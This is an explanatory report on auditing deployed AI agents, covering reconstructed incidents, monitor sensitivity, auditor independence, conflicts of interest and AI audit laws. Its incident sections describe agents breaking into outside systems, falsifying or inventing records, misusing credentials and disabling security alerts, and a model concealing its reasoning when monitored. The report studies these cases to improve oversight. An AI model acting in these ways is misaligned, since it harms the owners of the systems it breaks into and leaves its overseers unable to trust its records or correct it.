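The case can't show how often such an investigation would succeed. Unlike in a test with planted violations, nobody has a full list of what the agents did, so nobody can calculate how much the team overlooked. The 7% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents in ordinary use falsify their records. It covers only agents that used one message board during one week, and many of them had impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about how they would be scored.

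OpenAI's cooperation may not be typical either. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, and OpenAI had publicly admitted responsibility before the researchers arrived. If nobody outside a company knew that its agents had caused damage, the company would have much less reason to invite researchers in, or to invite them back after they reported that its data was incomplete.

Future records may also be harder to read. The agents in this attack mostly wrote down what they were doing in recognisable English and rarely seemed concerned about human readers. An investigator who had only their actions would have found it much harder to explain why 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Blumenthal points out that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", with signs that it concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored.

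A second team could test some of the findings by analysing the same 1,300 transcripts with another company's model. The team would need OpenAI's permission, because the researchers could study the transcripts only on OpenAI's premises.

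## Using audit trails to oversee deployed agents that act without approval

Reviewing records works as oversight only if each finding leads to a decision by a named person with the power to carry it out. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could explain what the agents had done, but they couldn't make OpenAI change anything. The refund shop's auditor is in the same position.

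*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is more useful when nobody has to watch it, but accountability then depends more heavily on the permissions, records and procedures around it. If a company offers little more than a log, users and customers have to find and prove errors themselves, often when it is too late to stop them.

### From finding to correction

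The table shows five possible findings at the shop, with a decision that would answer each one.

| Finding | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's key can issue gift cards, which its task doesn't require | Narrow the permission | Security manager |
| The agent often misjudges refunds above $100 | Require approval for them | Head of customer service |
| A $49 refund went to the wrong card | Reverse the payment, or pay the right customer | Payments manager |
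| An email showed one customer's address to another | Notify the customer whose address it was | Data protection officer |
| Misdirected refunds continue and nobody knows why | Stop the agent | Duty manager |

The shop should choose these people before the audit, give each a deadline, and decide what happens if a deadline is missed. For example, the agent's payment limit could drop automatically from $200 to zero, so that staff have to approve every refund until someone answers the finding. With about 6,000 refunds a week, this would create enough extra work to get a manager's attention.

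The duty manager needs permission to stop the agent before anyone knows the cause. A complete stop leaves thousands of customers waiting, so the manager should also be able to suspend only the affected refunds, such as those to customers with two cards on file.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a correction of this kind. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's behaviour, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. OpenAI judged its own repair, so an outside auditor would still want to see how the corrected model handled the original failures.

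OpenAI explains that the new monitoring had to consider where a series of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed. The shop needs the same kind of check to catch an agent that splits a large refund into payments within the limit.

### Reversible and irreversible acts

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward works best when someone can undo them. If the agent puts a wrong note in a customer's file, an employee can correct it a week later, usually with little harm done. Refunds are harder to undo, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that an issued refund may require compensation instead of a reversal. The shop may never recover $49 refunded to a stranger's card, but it can pay the right customer and accept the loss. If the agent reveals a customer's address to someone, the shop can't undo the disclosure once that person has read it.

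Undoing a command may also leave its consequences in place. A programmer can restore the old version of a file after an agent changes it, but that doesn't retract software customers have already downloaded. So the shop has to classify each action by its consequences, including anything other systems do automatically.

Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, because a checkpoint that comes after a payment "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it. But people approve dangerous requests more readily when they have too many requests to review, so the shop should ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious and hard to repair. Some checks don't need a person. For example, the payment service could reject any refund to an account other than the one that paid for the order.

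The shop could also delay refunds, which are hard to reverse once paid. If it held every refund for 24 hours and ran a program over the held payments each night, it could cancel the misdirected ones before any money moved. Customers would wait a day longer for their refunds.

### How much damage precedes detection

Suppose a fault causes 50 bad refunds a week among the agent's 10,000 runs. At the end of each week, an auditor who never misses a violation reads a random sample of 300 runs. By the sampling formula, each audit has about a 78% chance of including at least one bad run. The average number of audits up to the first detection is

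1 / 0.78 = 1.28

or about 1.3. By then, the agent has made about 1.28 × 50 = 64 bad refunds. The average conceals some much worse cases. About one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22), the first two audits both miss the fault, and the agent makes 100 bad refunds while the shop receives two clean reports.

Rarer faults take longer to detect. If an agent issues one bad refund a week and the auditor reads 3% of each week's runs, each audit has a 3% chance of finding that week's bad refund, so detection takes an average of 33 weeks and 33 bad refunds. At that sampling rate, the auditor reads about one in 33 bad refunds, however often they occur.

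The shop can reduce the damage by reviewing runs sooner or by reviewing more of them. The table shows both for a fault that causes 50 bad refunds spread evenly over the week.

| Review | Transcripts people read each week | Average bad refunds by first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random 300, once a week | 300 | 64 |
| Random 43, every day | about 300 | 37 |
| Random 300, every day | 2,100 | 9 |
| AI reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, on every run as it ends | 239 flagged runs | 1.25, plus those paid while the flag waits |
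| Program that compares accounts on every payment | Only the flagged runs | 1, if the fault is a wrong account |

Daily samples reduce the damage by more than 40% with the same amount of reading, because the auditor no longer waits until Sunday to look at Monday's runs. Reading 300 runs a day reduces the damage further but takes about 50 hours of work each day. The AI reviewer's figure is valid only if the reviewer misses violations at random, so it doesn't apply to mistakes that the reviewer shares with the agent.

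An automatic alert also needs someone to read it. At fifty bad refunds a week, the agent makes about 19 more if the alert arrives at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 09:00 on Monday. The shop can prevent most of these by having the alert suspend the agent's payments until a person has looked.

The table also covers only the time up to the first detection. Each day the shop then spends reading, discussing and deciding adds about seven bad refunds. After a weekly audit, the shop also has to find the other affected customers, because a sample that reveals the fault contains only about two of the bad refunds on average.

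### Two documented delays

Two disclosures from AI companies show how long these steps can take. Both concern agents in internal training or testing rather than products that customers use, but in each case the company used old records to find out what its agents had done.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June 2026 | January 2026 |
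| The company found out | By 12 August | August |
| The company disclosed it | 10 September, to the agency | 9 September, to the public |

#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble finding the information and broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It opened non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read individual patients' records.

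Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay in responding to the breach from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team documented the breach during a review of billions of past runs, by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

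Faster review by OpenAI would have shortened only the first 54 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The first notice was inaccurate despite the extra time. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Anews reports that the company's later account listed credentials among the things accessed.

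Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it. When an agent acts on someone else's system, the agent's operator may hold the only record that anyone will search. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have handled its response better.

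OpenAI has since set itself target times for some disclosures. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of unintended model behaviour. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for publishing cases that are ready and 12 for those that need minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as complex, so the new targets might not have shortened the 29-day wait.

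The framework also lets OpenAI decide what to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others made them public.

#### Anthropic's missed transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

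The search missed a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic discovered this in August, only because it was assembling records to show METR, an outside organization. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the case in a report that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

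The wider search is better evidence than the first, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of its sensitivity. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it began. Claude may also be a poor judge of some transcripts. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. METR's testers have also found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring.

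Anthropic's quick disclosure in July also had a drawback. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. A company can avoid part of this problem by immediately telling affected organisations which systems an agent reached, and explaining the agent's motives later.

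### Monitoring and replaying real runs

OpenAI describes several ways it measures models' behaviour outside fixed tests. During training, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also monitors agents used inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

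OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Changes in users and tasks also make it hard to compare models. If the shop's violation rate falls after Christmas, for example, the agent may have improved, or customers may have stopped sending it difficult returns. Findings from OpenAI's own offices may not apply to other workplaces.

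OpenAI uses other AI agents to look for failures that monitoring might miss. These agents alter tasks and try to provoke misbehaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. These searches show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

Users' reactions can also reveal problems. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings permit it, for signs that the user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether the model caused the change. At the shop, this method might find customers whose refunds never arrived, but it could miss those who were refunded too much, since they have little reason to complain.

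Records of past runs can also help a company choose a correction. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 continued to take harmful actions until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clearer instructions might therefore have helped in the first case, but the second needed a block on the network connection.

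The shop could replay its bad refunds with a clearer instruction about customers who have two cards. If the agent still chose the wrong card, the shop would know to change the payment service instead. The replay would have to use simulated tools, or it would send the refunds again. OpenAI replays past programming sessions in a similar way, using a second model to imitate the tools' responses. It warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation to the agent and change how it behaves, so the shop should also sample real runs after the repair.

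### Who can use the record

Detailed logs don't give anyone the power to correct an error. Shi and DiFranzo, of Lehigh University, studied how much companies and researchers disclose about that power. They counted how many of 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, clearly described each part of the path from an agent's action to its correction.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
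|---|---|---|
| Records or monitoring of actions | 37 | 23 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Most documents mentioned the safeguards in the middle rows without explaining how they worked, so the "clearly" column alone understates how often they appeared. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that contained a lot of technical detail, and they report no independent check of their coding. Research papers often have no reason to describe a complaints procedure. The count supports their claim that public documents explain agents' actions better than the remedies for them, but not their broader argument that users bear the burden of proving errors, because they collected no data from users.

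The count also can't show how many companies could reconstruct what their agents did. A survey could measure this by asking a random sample of companies to produce the full record of a past run. Asking managers whether their logs are adequate would be less reliable, especially if the sponsor sells logging software.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that different people need different views of the same record. For example, the agent might send the $49 refund on order 7731 to the customer's own card, even though the customer's sister had paid for the order with card A.

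| Reader | What they need to know about refund R-5520 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Every tool call and error, and what the order system contained at the time |
| Auditor | The policy and model versions, the agent's permission, any override and the ledger entry |
| Customer | The amount, the card that received it and what the shop can still change |
| Sister | That the refund went to another card, on what basis, who is responsible and how to have it corrected |

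The sister shouldn't receive the full transcript, because it contains the customer's conversation. But she should be able to challenge the refund without access to the customer's account. If all four views show the number R-5520, staff can connect her complaint to the original evidence, provided the shop still has that evidence when she notices the missing money. A weekly sample is unlikely to include her refund, so the shop will probably learn of the mistake only if she complains, unless it also checks every payment automatically.

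## Who counts as an independent auditor, and what the law requires

Accountants' professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question. An auditor must have no interest in the client, or relationship with it, that could compromise the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this isn't enough for audits of AI agents. An auditor with no ties to the refund shop could still read its transcripts with the same model that runs the refund agent, or rely on a log that the shop could have edited. They therefore grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

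| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor's AI shares with the agent | E: who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The auditee, through a second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, who control the logs |
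| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The AI provider, by inventing records before a witness has their fingerprints |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No trained component, and no route to the data | Someone who can break the secure hardware in which the agent runs |

P stands for principal, the person or organisation in control. S stands for substrate, their word for the technical components on which an AI system depends. E stands for evidence. The overall grade, g, is the lowest of the three:

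g = min(P, S, E)

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion has to defeat only one of the three protections. If the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account, the overall grade is 0, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, S can't be higher than 1.

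By this measure, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack scores at most 1, because the researchers relied on logs that OpenAI controlled. Their AI analysts also ran on the same model as some of the attackers.

### Two audits of the refund agent

Suppose the shop's internal audit team checks the refund agent with a second agent built on the same model and tools. The second agent reads the log on the shop's servers. The team is separate from the people who run the refund agent but reports to the same managers, so P is 1. S is 0 and E is 1, so the overall grade is min(1, 0, 1) = 0.

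For a second audit, the shop hires an accounting firm whose AI reviewer uses another company's model and tools. The shop now signs its records and deposits their fingerprints with an outside witness. This audit scores 2 on every scale, so its overall grade is 2. Better technology alone couldn't raise the grade to 3, because the shop would still choose and pay the firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model what such grades might be worth. For a fault that the agent itself missed, the chance that an audit finds and reports it is

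d(P) × c(S) × e

Here d(P) is the chance that the auditor reports a fault after finding it, and c(S) is the chance that the auditor's AI finds it. The last factor, e, is 1 if the evidence can reveal that kind of fault, and 0 if it can't.

Imagine that a customer hides an instruction in a message, and it tricks the agent into paying a refund it should have refused. An ordinary log would contain the message, so e is 1 in both audits:

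- Internal audit: 0.6 × 0.099 × 1 = 5.9%
- Accounting firm: 0.9 × 0.509 × 1 = 45.8%

The middle factor makes most of the difference. The model assumes that the agent and the AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults, so the agent misses 100 out of 1,000. It also assumes that when the reviewer uses the same AI model as the agent, 90% of the agent's misses have a cause that makes the reviewer miss them too. The reviewer therefore misses 90 of the 100 and finds only about ten. Adding more reviewers that use the same AI model doesn't help, because they all miss the same 90. With another company's AI model, the shared portion drops to 46%. The reviewer then misses 46 faults for shared reasons and about three by coincidence, and finds about 51.

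Now suppose an employee rewrites the log to hide a refund. The internal team has nothing to compare the log with, so e is 0 and the chance of detection is zero. The accounting firm finds that the log no longer matches the witness's fingerprint, so the only chance that matters is the 90% chance that it reports the mismatch.

### What is measured and what is assumed

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed almost all of these numbers, including the 0.6 and 0.9, the 10% miss rate, and the 90% share for a reviewer with the same model. Nobody has measured how often internal teams report what they find. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the reporting chance and the 90% share within plausible limits, the internal audit's 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

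The 46% has some basis in a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together gave about as much information as two independent judges. The design effect formula converts that to a correlation of about 0.44. But those judges were scoring written answers, not auditing agents. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, also pointed out that the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how many faults all of them miss. Nine reviewers would all miss 4.6% of faults under one model that fits the data, but only 0.9% under another.

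The model leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find by reading the records. An internal team that reads transcripts carefully could do much better than 5.9%.

The single grade can also mislead. In the model, an internal team with a very different AI reviewer and the best evidence (P = 1, S = 3, E = 3) has at least a 51.6% chance of detecting each kind of fault. The accounting firm's minimum is 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher. For an outside firm that uses the auditee's model (P = 2, S = 0, E = 2), the minimum is only 8.9%. The exact figures mean little, but the difference is a reason to ask an outside auditor which model it uses before paying extra for its independence. Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest, because the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest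 grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three.

Evidence can receive a high grade and still be incomplete. Certisyn, a company that sells verification services, applied the scales to its own records of public web addresses. In 74 cases, the recording software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of such a record is correct, and a witness can store it, but the record may contain only the first part of the page. Certisyn also gave itself a 2 for P and acknowledges that this is a self-review of its independence.

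To replace the assumptions with measurements, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents and have auditors with each grade of S look for them. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose this experiment but have not run it. They also disclose that anyone who proposes such a framework may have an interest in the market for audits.

### Conflicts of interest

The first scale covers who appoints and pays the auditor, but an auditor can depend on a company in other ways. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the signatories urged AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several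 groups the same access as their own safety staff.

#### Fees and other business

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares paid AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Whoever runs the pool would also have to choose the evaluators, because a company that chose its own could still pick a lenient one.

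Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, involves a second kind of conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that its partnership with Accenture, announced in December 2025, includes a joint business group. Accenture works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An Accenture team that published a damaging finding about Anthropic's models could therefore make it harder for colleagues to promote them.

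The evaluators argue in their letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company they assess, which would appear to rule Accenture out. Neither company has answered this objection directly. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't address the conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

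#### Free computing and personal ties

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, which would avoid the problem of fees. But it gets some of the computing power it uses on their products for free, and it disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free computing is less of a temptation than a fee if the evaluator uses it all on the evaluation, but it still creates dependence. For example, the Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's credits for their AI analysis.

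METR has also disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. In response to such concerns, METR says it controls its own research methods and has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

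Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a ban on all personal ties would exclude many of the people who know what to look for. A narrower rule could bar people from auditing a company where a partner or close friend works, without excluding their whole organisation.

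#### Access that a company can withdraw

An evaluator who takes no money may still need the company's permission to return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

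SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had too little time to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Its agreement allowed five business days, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end had only four days. It disclosed all this, which lets readers allow for the limits but doesn't make up for the lost testing time.

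A company can also have partial control over what an auditor publishes. METR reviewed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text, so Anthropic couldn't make it publish a claim that METR rejected. But a company that can edit a draft can influence its emphasis. Tom's Guide notes that the summary explicitly leaves out whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints.

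The company's power to revoke access is the hardest of these conflicts to remove by private agreement. A contract can ban fees that depend on the result, and an evaluator can reassign staff with personal ties, but it can't ensure that the company will invite it back. Admitting several groups at once would help, because one group's harsh findings would expose another's leniency, though the company would still choose all of them. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

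### Duties to keep logs and duties to be audited

The table compares five laws by whether they require logs and whether they require audits. Both matter because without required logs the useful records may be gone, and without required audits an auditor may have no right to read them. In the Illinois and New York laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most powerful kind of AI model.

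| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | What an outsider may see | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Keep logs | Regulators can demand the logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Have an independent audit every year | The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
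| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state to designate them | Meet the state's criteria | No right of access | The state sets criteria by 1 January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Register and stay independent | No right of access | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
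| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety information and report incidents | No auditor | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

#### The European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period and to monitor how the system works.

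Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 doesn't require logs that reveal tampering. A company can therefore comply by keeping records it could rewrite. Such records would get a 1 for evidence.

The EU has postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so these articles wouldn't require the shop to keep transcripts.

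High-risk systems also have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, some providers can assess themselves, and others need an outside body that a government has authorised. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade self-assessment 1 and outside assessment 3 for who controls the auditor. Article 43 doesn't address whether the assessor's AI shares a model with the system or who could have altered the evidence.

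#### Illinois

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety practices and disclosure.

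The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits resemble those in OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators, but here the law gives the auditor a right to the material.

The auditor's report must describe the methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the people involved. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with any permitted redactions, and explain what kind of information it removed and why. This gives readers some idea of how much the auditor saw.

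The Act doesn't require developers to log what their agents do. An auditor might still need such logs, because a developer's framework has to cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that they get around oversight. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent, for example, the auditor could ask how much of the agents' traffic the monitors covered. But if the developer had promised less, or kept few records, the auditor could learn little about its agents and still find that it had complied.

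The Act's independence rules are also narrower than those in the evaluators' letter. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term would cover shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a joint business group or free computing credits. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an Illinois audit could score at most 2 on who controls the auditor.

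The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and less for a larger one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The embarrassment of a bad report may deter companies more than the fine does.

#### California

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first of two laws the governor signed on 9 September 2026. This law requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the findings. The law states that no company has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

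A company may still have a reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that follows a standard identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Before the law passed, BSA, a software industry group, objected that the state risked favouring particular methods too early and leading people to expect that companies need a state-designated auditor. It wanted policymakers to decide first where independent verification is necessary. The objection has some merit, since California has begun to regulate the supply of auditors without deciding who needs an audit.

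The second law is stricter about independence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not accept work covered by the law if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not audit systems they helped to build. Nobody may work on an audit of a company if they had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Auditors also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version banned them from joining the company for a year afterwards, but legislators removed that rule.

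The law covers business relationships as well as financial ones, so the independence of a firm in Accenture's position would be more open to question than under the Illinois Act. But it allows ordinary fees and doesn't address auditors' fear of losing access. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

The law also requires auditors to report material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. If the refund shop withheld 10 of 300 sampled transcripts in an audit covered by the law, the auditor would have to describe the gap. The law wouldn't cover an audit of the shop's own refund policy unless state law required the controls under review.

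#### New York and other rules

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier models, as laws that rely on companies' own disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes in its comparison with Illinois that neither law requires a yearly independent audit.

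Some laws already require audits of narrower kinds of AI. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company, not whether the auditor uses the same model as the tool or how good the evidence is. The British government's risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, recommends testing by people outside the project team, but a department could follow that advice with testers who use the same model as the system they are testing.

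### The White House accord and pending decisions

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It is useful mainly because customers and journalists can ask each company which auditor it has hired and on what terms.

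Several governments are considering binding rules. California's governor asked experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether to require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate AI audit. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Illinois would let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, provided the federal rules included independent audits at least as demanding as those Illinois requires. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement that calls for independent evaluations.

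A legal duty doesn't guarantee a serious audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But without strong requirements, Bauer-Kahan expects companies to test their models merely to reassure the public. Both problems are more likely if the law requires an audit but doesn't specify the questions it must answer, the access auditors get or the evidence they need.

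### Professional standards

Standards could supply some of this detail, but none of the main ones yet covers the whole audit of an agent's work.

ISO/IEC 42006, finalised in 2025, sets rules for organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. It requires these organisations to be impartial, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't address shared models or altered evidence. A certificate under this scheme covers how a company manages its AI, so it wouldn't show whether the refund agent paid the right people.

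ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems in general and was still a draft in 2025. Once final, it could give companies a common format for recording events, though auditors would still have to check that a log contains the fields they need.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes voluntary guidelines for auditing against its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures. Its 2025 *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* deals more directly with agents and covers how to attack them in tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander draw on it for the part of their procedure where the auditor probes an agent's behaviour.

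The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard written for AI agents, in 2025. The standard is already in use and combines a review of a company's controls, including its logs of what the agent does, with technical tests of the agent. AIUC also works on insurance for AI agents. An insurer loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent and then has to pay claims, but it earns more if more companies seek certificates and cover.

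Under AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio used, evaluators answer set questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. It can't make a company grant more time or access, but using the same questions makes evaluations easier to compare.

Auditors also need standards for their own AI tools. Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and only one had any indicators for it. These firms probably had little practice measuring an AI reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
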